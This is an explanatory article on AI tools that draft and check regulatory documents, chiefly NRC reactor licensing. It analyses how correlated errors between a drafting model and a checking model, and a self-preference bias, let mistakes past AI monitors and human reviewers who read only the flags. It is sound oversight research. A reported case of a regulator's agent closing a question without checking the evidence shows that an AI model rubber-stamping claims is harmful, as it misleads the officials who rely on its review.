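# When the same AI drafts a determination and helps review it

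## What does it mean for one AI to draft a determination and help review it?

Regulators, companies, hospitals and courts now use language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to write documents that decide something and, increasingly, to check those documents before a person signs them. For example, a company that wants to build a nuclear reactor in the United States must send the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, an application with many chapters of safety analysis. An AI tool can write one of these chapters from the company's engineering documents, as the Department of Energy (2026) showed in a trial that produced 208 pages in a day. A second AI, a "reviewing agent" of the kind the department planned as its next step, would check the chapter against NRC guidance. An engineer would then read the chapter, or the reviewing agent's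 report on it, and sign. If both systems run on the same model, or on models that go wrong in the same places, it is unclear how much checking has taken place.

A *determination* is a document by which someone with authority decides a matter: a permit, a safety evaluation, a refusal of insurance cover, a court order. The *drafter* is the person or system that writes the first full text of a determination, or of the application behind it. The *checker* is the person or system that examines the draft for errors before anyone signs it. The *signatory* is the human who is legally answerable for the determination. In the reactor case, the NRC makes the determination, so the signatory in the strict sense is someone at the NRC. The company's engineer answers only for the application.

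Reviewers of such documents look for errors, such as a wrong unit, a missing test report or a citation to a repealed rule, but they also test the judgment behind the document. When the NRC reviewed a reactor design by the company NuScale, nobody had a clear definition of a "credible" event. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues, 2026) describes how this kind of gap leaves applicant and regulator arguing over which events need mitigation. Proofreading cannot settle that argument, because someone has to decide what counts as credible and be ready to defend the choice.

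Review also makes a particular person answerable. An AI checker can find errors and raise doubts about a judgment, but nobody can fire it or take it to court. In the United Kingdom, a power that legislation gives a minister belongs to that minister and the department. Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024), in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, conclude that officials who rely on an algorithm uncritically are probably breaking the law, either by "fettering" their discretion (following a rule blindly instead of considering the case) or by handing that discretion to a software supplier.

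### How a model drafts from documents

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment from the text before it. Training on a vast body of text makes its writing fluent, but that text contains little about any one company's reactor, so drafting tools add a search, usually through *retrieval-augmented generation*. The software splits the source documents into passages and, for each section of the draft, retrieves the passages that best match the topic. It gives these to the model along with instructions, and the model generates the section from them. Each statement has a citation to the passage it is based on, so readers can check it.

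Gordian, the tool in the Department of Energy's trial, follows this pattern, according to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026). Gordian drew on safety analyses by human experts, the NRC's document database and federal regulations. Experts also wrote instructions that restrict the model to statements it can cite and require it to do a round of self-checks.

Tying the text to documents reduces fabrication but does not eliminate it, because the model still writes by computing likely text, and a false sentence can be as likely as a true one. The search may return a superseded version of a report or miss the page that matters. The model may join two passages with a plausible link that neither contains, or mistake what a figure stands for. Nuclear News reported that Gordian had some trouble telling a parameter's safety limits from its operating range. An error of that sort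 can come with a genuine citation, since the number is in the source.

Dave and colleagues designed a channel through which an applicant's AI agents and a regulator's could exchange licensing questions. They warn of "fluent but unsupported claims". Their design requires every binding entry by an agent to be traceable to a source and leaves to a human any entry that is not. This rule is sensible, but a citation shows only that the source exists, so somebody still has to read the source and check whether it supports the sentence.

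### How drafter and checker converge

A *shared error* is a mistake that both drafter and checker make or accept. Agreement between them doesn't reveal it. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) points out that two models agree when both are right and also when both have made the same mistake. The *false agreement rate* is the share of false claims that two checkers both accept as true. *Error correlation* measures how strongly their mistakes fall on the same items, with 0 meaning no linear association. The arrangements below are ordered from the closest tie between drafter and checker to the loosest.

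| Arrangement | Example | Independence lost |
|---|---|---|
| Same session | A caseworker has a chatbot draft a refusal letter, then types "check this for mistakes" | Of context: the check starts from the drafting conversation and its assumptions |
| Same model, new session | A colleague pastes the finished letter into a fresh window of the same chatbot | Of training: the gaps in knowledge are identical |
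| Two models of one family | A developer's large model drafts and its cheaper small model checks | Of training, in large part: the data and design overlap |
| Different models, same documents and instructions | Two developers' models work from one safety file and one set of guidelines | Of evidence: a mistake or omission in the file reaches both |
| One vendor for applicant and regulator | A reactor company and the agency subscribe to the same licensing software | Of institutions: two separate bodies depend on one supplier |
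| A human who reads only the AI's summary | An official approves a permit from a one-page brief | Of reading: the person never meets the evidence directly |

Opening a new session is the easiest way to partly separate the review from the drafting. There is reason to expect this to help, because *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often fail to correct errors in their own output but correct the same errors when they come from outside. *Self-preference*, a model's tendency to rate its own text above equally good text by others, could also make a model more lenient toward its own draft.

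The direct evidence is less encouraging. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation script, and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. Reviews in a fresh session, with only the finished text in view, found 27 per cent of the errors. A single review in the original session found 28 per cent, and a second review in that session found 23 per cent, with more false alarms. This is a small study by one author, so it does not rule out a benefit from a fresh session, but it gives no reason to treat a review in one as a second opinion.

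Opening a new context window does not change the model. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models as solvers and checkers on nine sets of problems with known answers. They measured *verifier gain*, which is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. If a model answers 60 per cent of questions correctly, and 75 per cent of the answers that pass the check are correct, the gain is 15 percentage points. The gain was smallest when models checked their own answers, larger when they checked answers from other models in the same family, and largest when they checked answers from other families. Strong models were also more likely to accept a wrong answer when it came from themselves or a model in the same family. The problems were mostly mathematics, logic and quiz questions with a definite answer, which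 most permit decisions do not have.

Same-model checking can still be worth doing if the checker gets something the drafter did not use. In *VeriHarness*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) had the drafting model check its own work, but gave it the source files, tools for recomputing figures, and written descriptions of how such documents tend to fail. Across five collections of office tasks, average scores rose by a little over six points compared with a single draft. Access to the files alone, without the checking procedure and the descriptions, gave only about half the improvement in choosing the best draft. Running the model ten times and trusting the consensus is risky. In the same study, 34 per cent of the values on which all ten drafts agreed were wrong on tasks from banking, law and consulting.

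Two AI models with different names can have a lot in common, and the connection can be hard to see. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lists inheritance as a separate form of relatedness, alongside being the same model and belonging to the same family. Inheritance occurs when a developer builds one model by adapting another or by training it on the other's output. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.9 per cent of the time on questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no published link between the two models.

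Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company share more errors, and that accurate models do too, even when they come from different companies. This is a problem for buyers, who will want two accurate models. When Gorbett and colleagues paired models from different families, error correlation fell but the false agreement rate barely changed, because that rate also depends on how often each model is wrong.

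Models with nothing in common can still fail together if they work from the same text. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave AI coding agents from several developers the same specification for a missile-launch program. They ran the 48 resulting programs that passed an initial screening on a million test inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 of these inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the joint failures were traced to hard or ambiguous passages in the specification. A majority vote among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. If a safety file left a key term undefined, two AI reviewers would presumably make similar mistakes, and neither could check a document missing from the file.

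An applicant and an agency can end up sharing an AI vendor without intending to. If each picks the best product on the market, they may well pick the same one. The NRC already uses AI itself. Graham (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*, reported that Basia Sall, the agency's deputy chief AI officer, said in June 2026 that the technology was shortening reviews. In the pilot by Dave and colleagues, the applicant's agents and the regulator's had a common basic design but separate private documents and different specialist roles. Separate documents protect the independence of the evidence, but they don't address a weakness in a model that both sides use.

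A simulation by Kim and colleagues, though about hiring, gives some idea of the risk when separate bodies rely on similar tools. Each of 20 firms interviewed the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a model picked at random. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere. Had the firms ranked applicants independently, the figure would have been around 0.3 per cent.

### The human reader

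The human checker comes last in the table because a person shares no training data with a language model. But someone who reads only a summary cannot find what it leaves out, and may then miss as much as the checker most closely tied to the drafter. In the design by Dave and colleagues, an agent that reaches a legally binding step sends a human a summary of the proposed action, and the step cannot take effect until that person signs. Reviewers can also open the full record at any time and intervene, and how independent the signature is depends on whether they open it.

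Two habits of mind make this less likely to happen or to help. *Automation bias* means following a machine's output, or overlooking what it omits, when other available evidence points to a different conclusion. According to Zerilli and colleagues, it affects experts as much as novices and seems to get worse as the automation gets better, though making people accountable for their decisions appears to partly counteract it.

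*Anchoring* is the influence of a first figure or text on a later judgment, even when the person judging means to start afresh. An engineer who has just read that a safety margin is 12 per cent will probably find it harder to arrive at 4 per cent than one who starts from the test data. Unlike automation bias, anchoring does not require trust in machines, since a draft by a human colleague can have the same effect.

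In permitting, the law normally places the *burden of proof*, the duty to show that a claim is true, on the applicant. The company therefore has to show the NRC that its reactor is safe, and the NRC does not have to prove otherwise.

An agency that remains unconvinced can send a *request for additional information* (RAI), a formal question that the applicant must answer before the review can proceed. In the design by Dave and colleagues, the agents try informal questions first and a human must approve any RAI, which makes sending one "a deliberate, costly act". This saves time on routine queries. It also means that the applicant has no formal duty to answer a reviewer's doubt until both steps are complete.

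A review can be independent in two ways. The AI check can be independent of the AI draft, and the human check can be independent of both. Suppose an agency buys its checking model from a different developer than the applicant's and gives it separate source files, and an official then signs based on a one-page summary. The AI check may be fairly independent, but there is hardly any human check. Now suppose an engineer has one chatbot draft and review a chapter in a single session, but works out the pressure limits from the test data before opening the draft. The chatbot's review adds little, but the engineer's could still catch a wrong limit that the chatbot wrote and then approved.

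## How are permits and rules already being drafted and checked with AI?

American agencies and the laboratories that work for them have started using AI to write and check official documents, though much of this is still being tested. The table lists the main projects, beginning with those already in use. Most come from nuclear licensing, where the documents are long and the White House has set deadlines for reviewing them.

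| Tool | What it does | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| SimplifAI | Helps NRC staff review applications | In use |
| Elsa | Helps staff of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) read, summarise and write | In use since June 2025 |
| Gemini at the Department of Transportation | Drafts federal regulations | Used for at least one rule, unpublished when reported |
| Gordian | Turns safety documents into chapters of an NRC application | Trial; pilot with volunteers' documents planned |
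| Microsoft's permitting tool at Idaho National Laboratory | Drafts safety chapters with several AI agents, including reviewers | Trial; first use on a real project planned |
| PermitAI | Helps staff search past environmental reviews and handle new ones | In development |
| Regulatory Context Protocol | Lets a regulator's AI agents question an applicant's | Demonstrated on a mock application; proposed for real ones |
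| Reviewing agent for Gordian's drafts | Would check drafts against NRC guidance | Proposed |

### Drafting a reactor application

For the Department of Energy's trial, experts had already written a preliminary safety analysis for a generic gas-cooled reactor, in the form the department requires for demonstration reactors. Gordian, which the company Everstar built on Microsoft's cloud platform, converted that analysis into chapter 5 of an NRC licence application. The department compares the one day this conversion took with the four to six weeks a team typically needs. The four to six weeks is an estimate of usual practice, not the time people took to write this chapter. The one day is the time taken to generate the text, so it presumably leaves out the time spent writing Gordian's instructions and checking the chapter.

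One expert checked the result for accuracy, gaps, consistency and grammar. A department spokesperson told Nuclear News that the expert found it "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document", meaning a first issue that engineers expect to revise. The department's announcement was more favourable, praising the chapter's quality, rigour and depth. Neither account gives an error count, and one favourable review is weak evidence about what the expert may have missed.

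The weakness that the spokesperson did mention, confusion between safety limits and operating ranges, is serious. An operating range covers the values at which the plant normally runs, while a safety limit is a value it must not cross. If a chapter gives the safety limit as the top of the operating range, it shows no margin between them. This kind of mistake is hard to reconcile with the announcement's description of Gordian's output as "computed and verified, not inferred".

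Gordian also flagged information that was missing from its source documents or inconsistent between them. The spokesperson argued that such problems might otherwise go unnoticed through several rounds of human review. This is probably the best argument for the tool, because someone reading one long document at a time can easily overlook a mismatch with another. The strength of the argument depends on how many problems Gordian missed and how many it flagged wrongly, and neither account gives those figures.

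The department also wants AI to do more of the checking. Besides the reviewing agent, it plans a tool to record and resolve discrepancies and a scheme for scoring confidence in Gordian's work. Neither the announcement nor Nuclear News names the language model inside Gordian or the one intended for the reviewing agent, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewing agent will share Gordian's weaknesses.

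A study from Idaho National Laboratory, published a month before the Gordian announcement, has a much fuller record of what went wrong. In *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) had a pre-release Microsoft tool write the opening chapter of a safety analysis for a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor inside a test building called DOME. In this tool, one AI agent divides up the work, and others search the source files, write the sections and review them. All the agents ran on gpt-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, because it was the only text model that the laboratory's government cloud permitted for the tool. The same model therefore wrote and reviewed the sections, with different instructions for each task.

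Nuclear safety analysts then read the chapter and found systems that belong to other kinds of reactor, such as boric acid control and emergency core cooling. One reviewer objected to a power rating of 600 megawatts of heat, 30 times the maximum DOME can host. The analysts also found leftover instructions, first-person remarks and parts of the AI agents' conversation with each other. Some sections described what they should contain instead of providing it.

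The team separately compared the Microsoft tool's version of one section with versions by two newer models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The design document limits leakage from the containment building to 5,500 cubic centimetres per second. Both newer models gave that limit, but the Microsoft tool gave 10,500, which appeared in none of the sources. Some of the tool's errors probably came from using an old model, and today's tools should make fewer errors like this one.

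The study can't show whether the review agents let mistakes through because they ran on the drafter's model, since too much else went wrong at once. The function for validating the whole document was not working. A cap on the number of turns cut the agents off mid-conversation, which is how some of their dialogue ended up in the text. The search software could not read tables or images, the team wrote its prompts without the analysts' help, and the source files lacked several values because the reactor was hypothetical. To find out how much the shared model mattered, the team would have to give the same drafts to review agents on a different model, with everything else working.

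The study also shows that a setting readers don't see can affect what a chapter leaves out. The tool retrieves only passages that match the topic closely enough, and the user sets the cut-off. At 20 per cent, the draft included many features that are common in nuclear plants but that the team could not clearly trace to the source files. At 100 per cent, it stayed close to the sources but omitted the wind and snow loads, which the 80 per cent version had included. These are impressions from one section, and the output varies from run to run. Still, an AI checker that searched the same files with the same cut-off could miss the same loads, and the analysts would have to know the files well to notice.

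The analysts estimated that starting from this draft would save about half the time of writing the document by hand, but nobody timed them. Their estimate is still some evidence, because they do this work and had just listed the draft's faults at length. The Department of Energy has since cited a study by the National Reactor Innovation Center, which sponsored the Idaho work, for possible savings of up to 50 per cent in both writing and regulatory review. The Idaho study has no evidence about review times.

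### Review inside the NRC

The NRC has its own tool, SimplifAI, for handling the applications it receives. *NRC’s AI Journey* (Flanders and Sall, 2025) describes it as the agency's first internal AI tool, delivered in 2025. The plans the paper gives for 2026 included piloting AI agents and using AI in acceptance reviews, which check whether an application is complete enough to examine.

The most detailed public account concerns power uprates, which are requests to run an existing reactor at a higher output. According to Nakanishi's *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews*, such a review covers about 120 technical areas and involves 17 NRC branches, and the agency wants to finish in under 12 months. SimplifAI offers staff "companions" for this work. Each one combines a standing instruction on how to behave with documents selected by staff and prompts they have written in advance.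 The model is meant to answer from material someone has already vetted.

One companion, for project managers, writes a one-page summary of the plant and the proposed changes, helps prepare the first meeting and checks whether the application has the required parts. A second, for technical reviewers, compares an application with earlier ones, checks it against questions the NRC has asked before, extracts the relevant licence conditions and supplies templates for the evaluation. Staff were still testing prompts for the second companion on live applications when Nakanishi gave his presentation.

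Most of these tasks are routine, and a mistake in a meeting summary will probably do little harm. The exception is a prompt that asks the model to sort the technical sections of an application into three bins under the NRC's guidance for a "graded approach", which matches the depth of review to the importance of the topic. If the model puts a difficult section in the bin for light review, an engineer may never look at it closely enough to catch the mistake. The prompt requires the model to name the criterion behind each choice and explain it, so a project manager can check the sorting line by line, but managers may not do this when there are dozens of lines.

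Checking an application against old questions should work well for problems the NRC has met before, and it gives new employees access to what colleagues learned over decades. It has a similar limit, though, because it helps less with problems that no earlier reviewer raised. Nakanishi also says that, as his colleagues build the tool, they are asking which requests for additional information are still necessary and what a safety evaluation should look like now. The tool may therefore change what the NRC asks as well as how quickly it asks.

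Neither presentation names SimplifAI's model, but the two sides do share a supplier, Microsoft. *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that Microsoft 365 Copilot is one of four entries in the NRC's inventory of AI uses. Microsoft also made the drafting tool in the Idaho study, and Gordian runs on Microsoft's cloud. The two sides may still use different models.

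The NRC says AI is taking months off licensing reviews, Graham reports. Testing that claim would require comparing reviews done with AI against similar ones done without it, because the NRC has been getting faster for other reasons too. Dave and colleagues cite agency figures showing that improvements not involving AI cut staff hours by 35 per cent and schedules by 40 per cent on licensing actions for operating reactors. The NRC also credits measures such as reusing environmental information from one Kairos reactor review in the next. It finished its safety evaluation of TerraPower's Kemmerer plant in 18 months, nine months early. AI may have helped with some of this, but a shorter review is not by itself evidence that AI contributed, and it is not evidence that reviewers caught as much as before.

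### Agents on both sides

With SimplifAI, people handle the communication between the NRC and the applicant. Dave and colleagues at Argonne and Idaho national laboratories designed a channel, the Regulatory Context Protocol, through which AI agents would handle much of it. The team built a working pilot and ran it on a mock application for software that monitors equipment in a sodium test loop.

In one exchange, the regulator's agent asked how often the software would raise false alarms or miss a fault, and the applicant's agent supplied the figures. The regulator's agent then asked how quickly the software would detect particular faults and whether anyone had validated the error rates. The applicant's agent answered with detection times and the results of 10,000 simulated runs, and said a validation report was available. The exchange was marked as resolved without the regulator's agent asking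 for the report. The two rounds took less than two minutes, and no human had to approve them.

The protocol would allow formatting checks, cross-referencing, and factual questions with their follow-ups to proceed without a person. It would require a human signature only for binding acts, such as issuing a formal request for additional information (RAI), submitting an application or releasing a safety evaluation. But the false-alarm rate of a monitoring system is a substantive matter. If the regulator's agent accepts an answer like the one above too readily, there will be no RAI for a human to sign, and perhaps nothing to prompt anyone to check the answer.

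The second exchange went better. The regulator's agent asked about software testing, got an incomplete answer, asked again and then drafted a formal RAI for a human to approve. This shows that the agents can escalate, but the exchange was a weak test of the regulator's agent because the applicant's agent had volunteered that its test reports were unfinished and lacked independent quality review. A harder test would plant a flaw that the applicant's agent has no record of or does not mention.

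Dave and colleagues do not say which language model the pilot's agents used, so it is unclear whether both sides ran on the same one. For their study of NRC records, they used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to classify 1,236 documents from the files of advanced reactor applications. They report that 95 per cent of these "proceed without blocking issues", and take this as a sign that agents could settle much of the traffic.

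The inference is weaker than it looks, because a question can have no blocking issue and still be very hard. A blocking issue here means waiting for something external, such as guidance from the NRC or data from a vendor. In the same paper's cost model, which takes its proportions from the same documents, only 12 per cent of RAIs are routine and 24 per cent standard. The other 64 per cent are complex or novel, and a complex one takes an average of 120 hours of work.

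The projected savings come from a model, not from the pilot. It starts with 4,000 RAIs, roughly the number in the NuScale review, at an average of 89 hours each and $250 an hour, which comes to about $89 million. In their middle scenario, the researchers assume AI can replace 95 per cent of the labour for routine questions, 85 per cent for standard ones, 72 per cent for complex ones and 55 per cent for novel ones. That cuts the cost to $28 million, and across the scenarios it ranges from $21 million to $44 million. The time needed falls from 42 months to 15.

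The researchers estimated these shares themselves, citing consultancies' projections and research on consultants and programmers who worked faster with AI. None of that evidence concerns reactor safety reviews. In the middle scenario, the human work on a complex question drops from 120 hours to about 34 across both organisations. The model counts the other 86 hours entirely as time saved, but an engineer presumably uses part of that time to understand the problem well enough to spot a bad answer.

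The researchers also modeled a review in which each side used AI to prepare its documents but people still handled the exchange between them. That review would take 21 months, half the baseline, and cost about $64 million in the middle scenario. Most of the time saved therefore does not require agents to settle questions with each other. Letting them do so, which removes people from the exchange, saves another six months and about $36 million.

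In a presentation that May, *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, Dave (2026) compared the protocol's $28 million and 15 months with NuScale's $500 million and seven years. This comparison makes the protocol look far better than the paper does, because the $500 million is what NuScale spent on its whole application, while the model covers only the work of handling RAIs. The like-for-like baseline is the paper's own $89 million and 42 months.

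### Rules, environmental reviews and medicines

The Department of Transportation wants to use AI to write regulations. ProPublica obtained records of the plan and interviewed six staff members. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told a meeting that a regulation should go from an idea to a complete draft, ready for the White House office that reviews rules, in 30 days. He said that getting a draft from Google's Gemini shouldn't take more than 20 minutes, and he described the quality he wanted as "good enough."

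At a demonstration in December 2025, a presenter told more than 100 employees that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work of writing regulations. He typed in keywords and got a document that resembled a notice of a proposed rule, though one employee recalled that it seemed to lack the text of the regulation. The presenter said staff would correct any errors, and one attendee took this to mean that their job would become proofreading. A staff member said the department had already used AI to draft a rule for the Federal Aviation Administration, which was still unpublished.

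ProPublica's account describes no AI checker, so the employees do the checking, but a department official predicted at a separate event that humans would eventually just monitor "AI-to-AI interactions". The department did not respond to ProPublica's questions. Its former acting chief AI officer, Mike Horton, compared the plan to having "a high school intern" write the rules. Bridget Dooling, who studies administrative law at Ohio State University, thought agencies should try the tools, but warned that producing a lot of words is different from making a good decision. The presenter had reportedly dismissed most of what goes into a rule's preamble as "word salad". The preamble is where an agency explains its reasons, so if nobody thinks it through, the agency may never do the reasoning the law expects of it.

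Environmental review is another obvious use for AI, because agencies must study a project's effects before approving it and the resulting documents can be enormous. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is developing PermitAI for the Department of Energy. The tool helps staff search past reviews and work through public comments on new ones. The laboratory has also released a large collection of past reviews for others to build on. The collection is useful, but a developer's consultant could draft from the same reviews that an agency then uses to check the draft. A mistake that had gone uncorrected in those reviews for years would look like established practice to both the consultant and the agency.

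In June 2025, the FDA launched Elsa, an AI tool whose uses included summarising reports of side effects and comparing drug labels. Press reports said it ran on Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic has published an account of how the drug company Novo Nordisk uses Claude to draft clinical study reports, the long documents on trial results that companies submit to regulators. Drafting reportedly takes about ten minutes, down from more than ten weeks. A company's report and an FDA reviewer's summary of it could therefore have come from the same family of models in 2025, but no public record shows whether this happened with any particular medicine.

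In July 2025 CNN reported complaints from FDA employees that Elsa had invented studies. Marty Makary, the agency's commissioner at the time, replied that he had not heard those concerns and that staff did not have to use Elsa. A reviewer can catch an invented study fairly easily by looking it up, but will have a harder time noticing that a summary left out a real side effect, especially if the company played down that effect in its own draft.

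### The critics and the time available

Writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, Guerra and Khlaaf sharply criticize the use of AI in nuclear licensing. They argue that the purpose of licensing is to reason about the plant, weigh different designs and communicate why the chosen one is safe, and that generating the documents with a language model helps with none of this. They add that very small mistakes in a licensing file can have catastrophic consequences, and that giving AI systems access to sensitive nuclear data could help nuclear weapons spread. They call the promised savings of time and money unsubstantiated.

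They are largely right about the savings so far, since the published figures are estimates and models. But they go too far in saying that AI cannot make licensing faster without defeating its purpose. In the Gordian trial, experts had already done the safety analysis, and the software changed its format. It is hard to see what understanding engineers lose by not retyping their own conclusions for a second agency. The argument is stronger against the Idaho arrangement, where a team without nuclear safety specialists produced a first draft of a safety chapter. Specialists corrected the draft afterwards, which is different from working out why a plant is safe.

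The agencies answer such worries by pointing to the people who remain in charge. The Department of Energy says that "experts design, AI accelerates, and experts validate". Nakanishi describes SimplifAI as support for professional judgment and insists that a human must always be involved. Caroline Carusone, the NRC's chief AI officer, said in September 2026 that she would measure success by whether inspectors spend less time on administration and reviewers find information faster, not by the number of tools. Wilkinson reports that she added that this must not compromise "the quality or independence of our regulatory decisions". These aims are sensible, but meeting them takes enough qualified people with enough time, and both are getting scarcer.

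Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, limits the NRC's review of a new reactor to 18 months and requires the agency to finish a wholesale revision of its regulations by 23 November 2026. The commissioners told a House subcommittee they were on track to meet this date, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC commissioners testify before U.S. House subcommittee*. But in September the chairman, Ho Nieh, told Reuters that the overhaul would continue "well into next year" (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*).

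The overhaul covers 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents, according to a letter to Nieh that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published in September. The letter includes a request that he justify each major change. These changes affect AI checking as well as staff workloads. A tool that compares applications with NRC guidance or earlier reviews needs a current record of which ones still apply. If a drafter and a checker work from the same outdated guidance, they could agree on an answer that was correct a year ago but no longer is.

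The NRC had a net loss of about 500 staff between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement, according to *Nuclear Power*, a September 2026 report from GAO, the audit office of Congress. The agency expects many more applications in the coming years. Congress gave it new powers in 2024 to hire directly, pay more and award bonuses, but by July 2026 it had used only the bonuses, for 18 employees. It had also repeatedly delayed a planning tool that would identify which skills it lacks most. The Department of Transportation has had a net loss of almost 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers, according to ProPublica.

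At a budget hearing in May, senators questioned the push to speed up licensing, and FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* (2026) reported that some of the NRC's own leaders also had doubts. The NRC Office of the Inspector General lists reforming regulation "while Ensuring Regulatory Integrity" first among the agency's challenges.

AI could relieve some of this pressure. If SimplifAI saves an experienced reviewer a day of searching, the reviewer can spend that day on a hard calculation. But applicants have the tools too, and a company that can produce a chapter in a day can also revise and resubmit it more often. In the model by Dave and colleagues, human review is already the slowest part of handling the hardest questions. Specialists review three novel questions a day, so the 252 that can run in parallel take 84 days, compared with 15 days for drafting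 and computation. If an agency fell behind its 18-month limit, those 84 days would be the largest block of time it could cut.

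## How many errors survive when the checker shares the drafter's mistakes?

The fewer people an agency has to read applications, the more it relies on its AI checker to catch errors. The number of errors that survive depends on how often the drafter is wrong, how often the checker is wrong, and how strongly their mistakes are correlated. Gorbett and colleagues combine these three factors in a short formula.

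Take a large set of false claims that could end up in a safety chapter, such as a wrong pressure limit or a test that never took place. Let p₁ be the share that the drafter accepts as true and p₂ the share that the checker accepts. The false agreement rate, FA, is the share that both accept. If their mistakes were independent, FA would be p₁ × p₂.

Mistakes that tend to coincide push FA above that. Score each system 1 for a false claim it accepts and 0 for one it rejects. The covariance of the two scores is FA − p₁p₂, the amount by which joint mistakes exceed chance. The error correlation ρ is this covariance divided by the two standard deviations, which for a yes-or-no score are √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)). Rearranging gives:

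FA = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. FA can't exceed the smaller of p₁ and p₂, because the two systems can't jointly accept more false claims than the more accurate one accepts alone.

Suppose the drafter accepts 10 per cent of false claims and the checker accepts 5 per cent. Out of 1,000 false claims, the drafter would write 100 into the chapter. If their errors are independent, the checker misses 5 of those. The two square roots, √(0.10 × 0.90) and √(0.05 × 0.95), multiply to about 0.065, so with a correlation of 0.26 the share that gets past both is 0.005 + 0.26 × 0.065 = 0.022, or 22 claims. With a correlation of 0.36, about 29 get through. At the highest possible correlation, about 0.69, 50 get through.

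The checker accepts 5 per cent of all false claims in each of these cases. But its job is to catch the drafter's errors, and at a correlation of 0.26 it accepts 22 per cent of those. A vendor that tested the checker on false claims in general would advertise the 5 per cent figure, and an agency that relied on it would expect less than a quarter of the errors that actually got through.

### What a human reader adds

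The example now adds an engineer who misses one false claim in five. We assume these misses are independent of the AI systems' mistakes, and that the engineer correctly settles every claim the checker flags. The table shows how many of the 1,000 false claims survive.

| Error correlation | Both AI systems accept | Survive if the engineer reads everything | Survive if the engineer reads only what the AI flags |
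|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.26 | 22 | 4 | 22 |
| 0.36 | 29 | 6 | 29 |
| 0.69 (limit) | 50 | 10 | 50 |

The last column repeats the second because the checker raises a flag only when it disagrees with the drafter. A shared error produces no disagreement, so the engineer never sees it. The column would be the same even if the engineer never made mistakes.

An AI check can leave more errors in a document if it leads people to read less of it. Without the checker, an engineer who reads the whole chapter misses 20 of the drafter's 100 errors. If the agency adds the checker and has the engineer read only the flags, 22 or 29 errors survive. If the drafter's and checker's errors were independent, only 5 would survive. With these error rates, more errors survive than without the checker once the correlation exceeds about 0.23.

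The one-in-five figure is invented, and a tired reader of a 208-page chapter might miss half the errors. In that case, reading only the flags would leave 29 errors instead of 50. But reading everything with the flags to hand leaves fewer errors than either alternative in every row.

The middle column is probably optimistic, since some false claims are hard for both people and models to catch. A plausible number with a real citation could get past the engineer for the same reason it got past the models. There is some evidence that people and models focus on different parts of a document. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), human reviewers of research papers and a group of AI reviewers commented on largely different paragraphs. This doesn't show that either group would have caught errors the other missed, because the human reviewers may care about different things.

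### How strongly models' errors coincide

The correlations of 0.26 and 0.36 come from Gorbett and colleagues, who tested 15 open-weight models (models whose developers publish the trained parameters) from five families. The models judged claims from five datasets covering simple facts, common misconceptions, reading comprehension, inference and film reviews. The researchers took each model's verdict from its text output, measured as how likely it was to answer "Yes" when asked whether the claim was true. They also took a separate verdict from a *probe*, a small classifier trained to tell from a model's internal activity whether the claim is true.

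The probes' errors had an average correlation of 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. Errors in the text outputs had a correlation of about 0.25 across all pairs. After the researchers adjusted for the models' tendency to say yes, pairs of text outputs jointly accepted 13.3 per cent of false claims and pairs of probes jointly accepted 9.1 per cent. The probes did better because they were more accurate, even though their errors were at least as correlated as those in the text outputs.

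Pairing models from different families lowered the false agreement rate only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. In the families with more than one model, the formula's correlation term fell from 4.9 to 3.8 percentage points, but the chance term, which diversity between families cannot reduce, rose slightly from 4.9 to 5.1. With a second type of probe, the total did not fall at all. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent, so the choice of the two models mattered far more than whether they came from the same family.

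This result depends on how weak the models were. Their probes were wrong about a fifth of the time, and at that error rate chance alone produces about half of all false agreements. In the worked example, with error rates of 10 and 5 per cent, chance produces only 5 of the 22 or 29 shared errors, so lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 removes almost a quarter of them. The more accurate the two systems are, the larger the share of these errors that comes from correlation, so using models from different families could help an agency with accurate tools more than the study suggests.

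Kim and colleagues found that accurate models also share more errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers and checked their choices against a benchmark. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as chance would predict. The formula gives a similar ratio of about 7.5. Two judges that are each wrong 8 per cent of the time, with an error correlation of 0.56, are both wrong on 4.8 per cent of pairs, compared with 0.64 per cent if their errors were independent.

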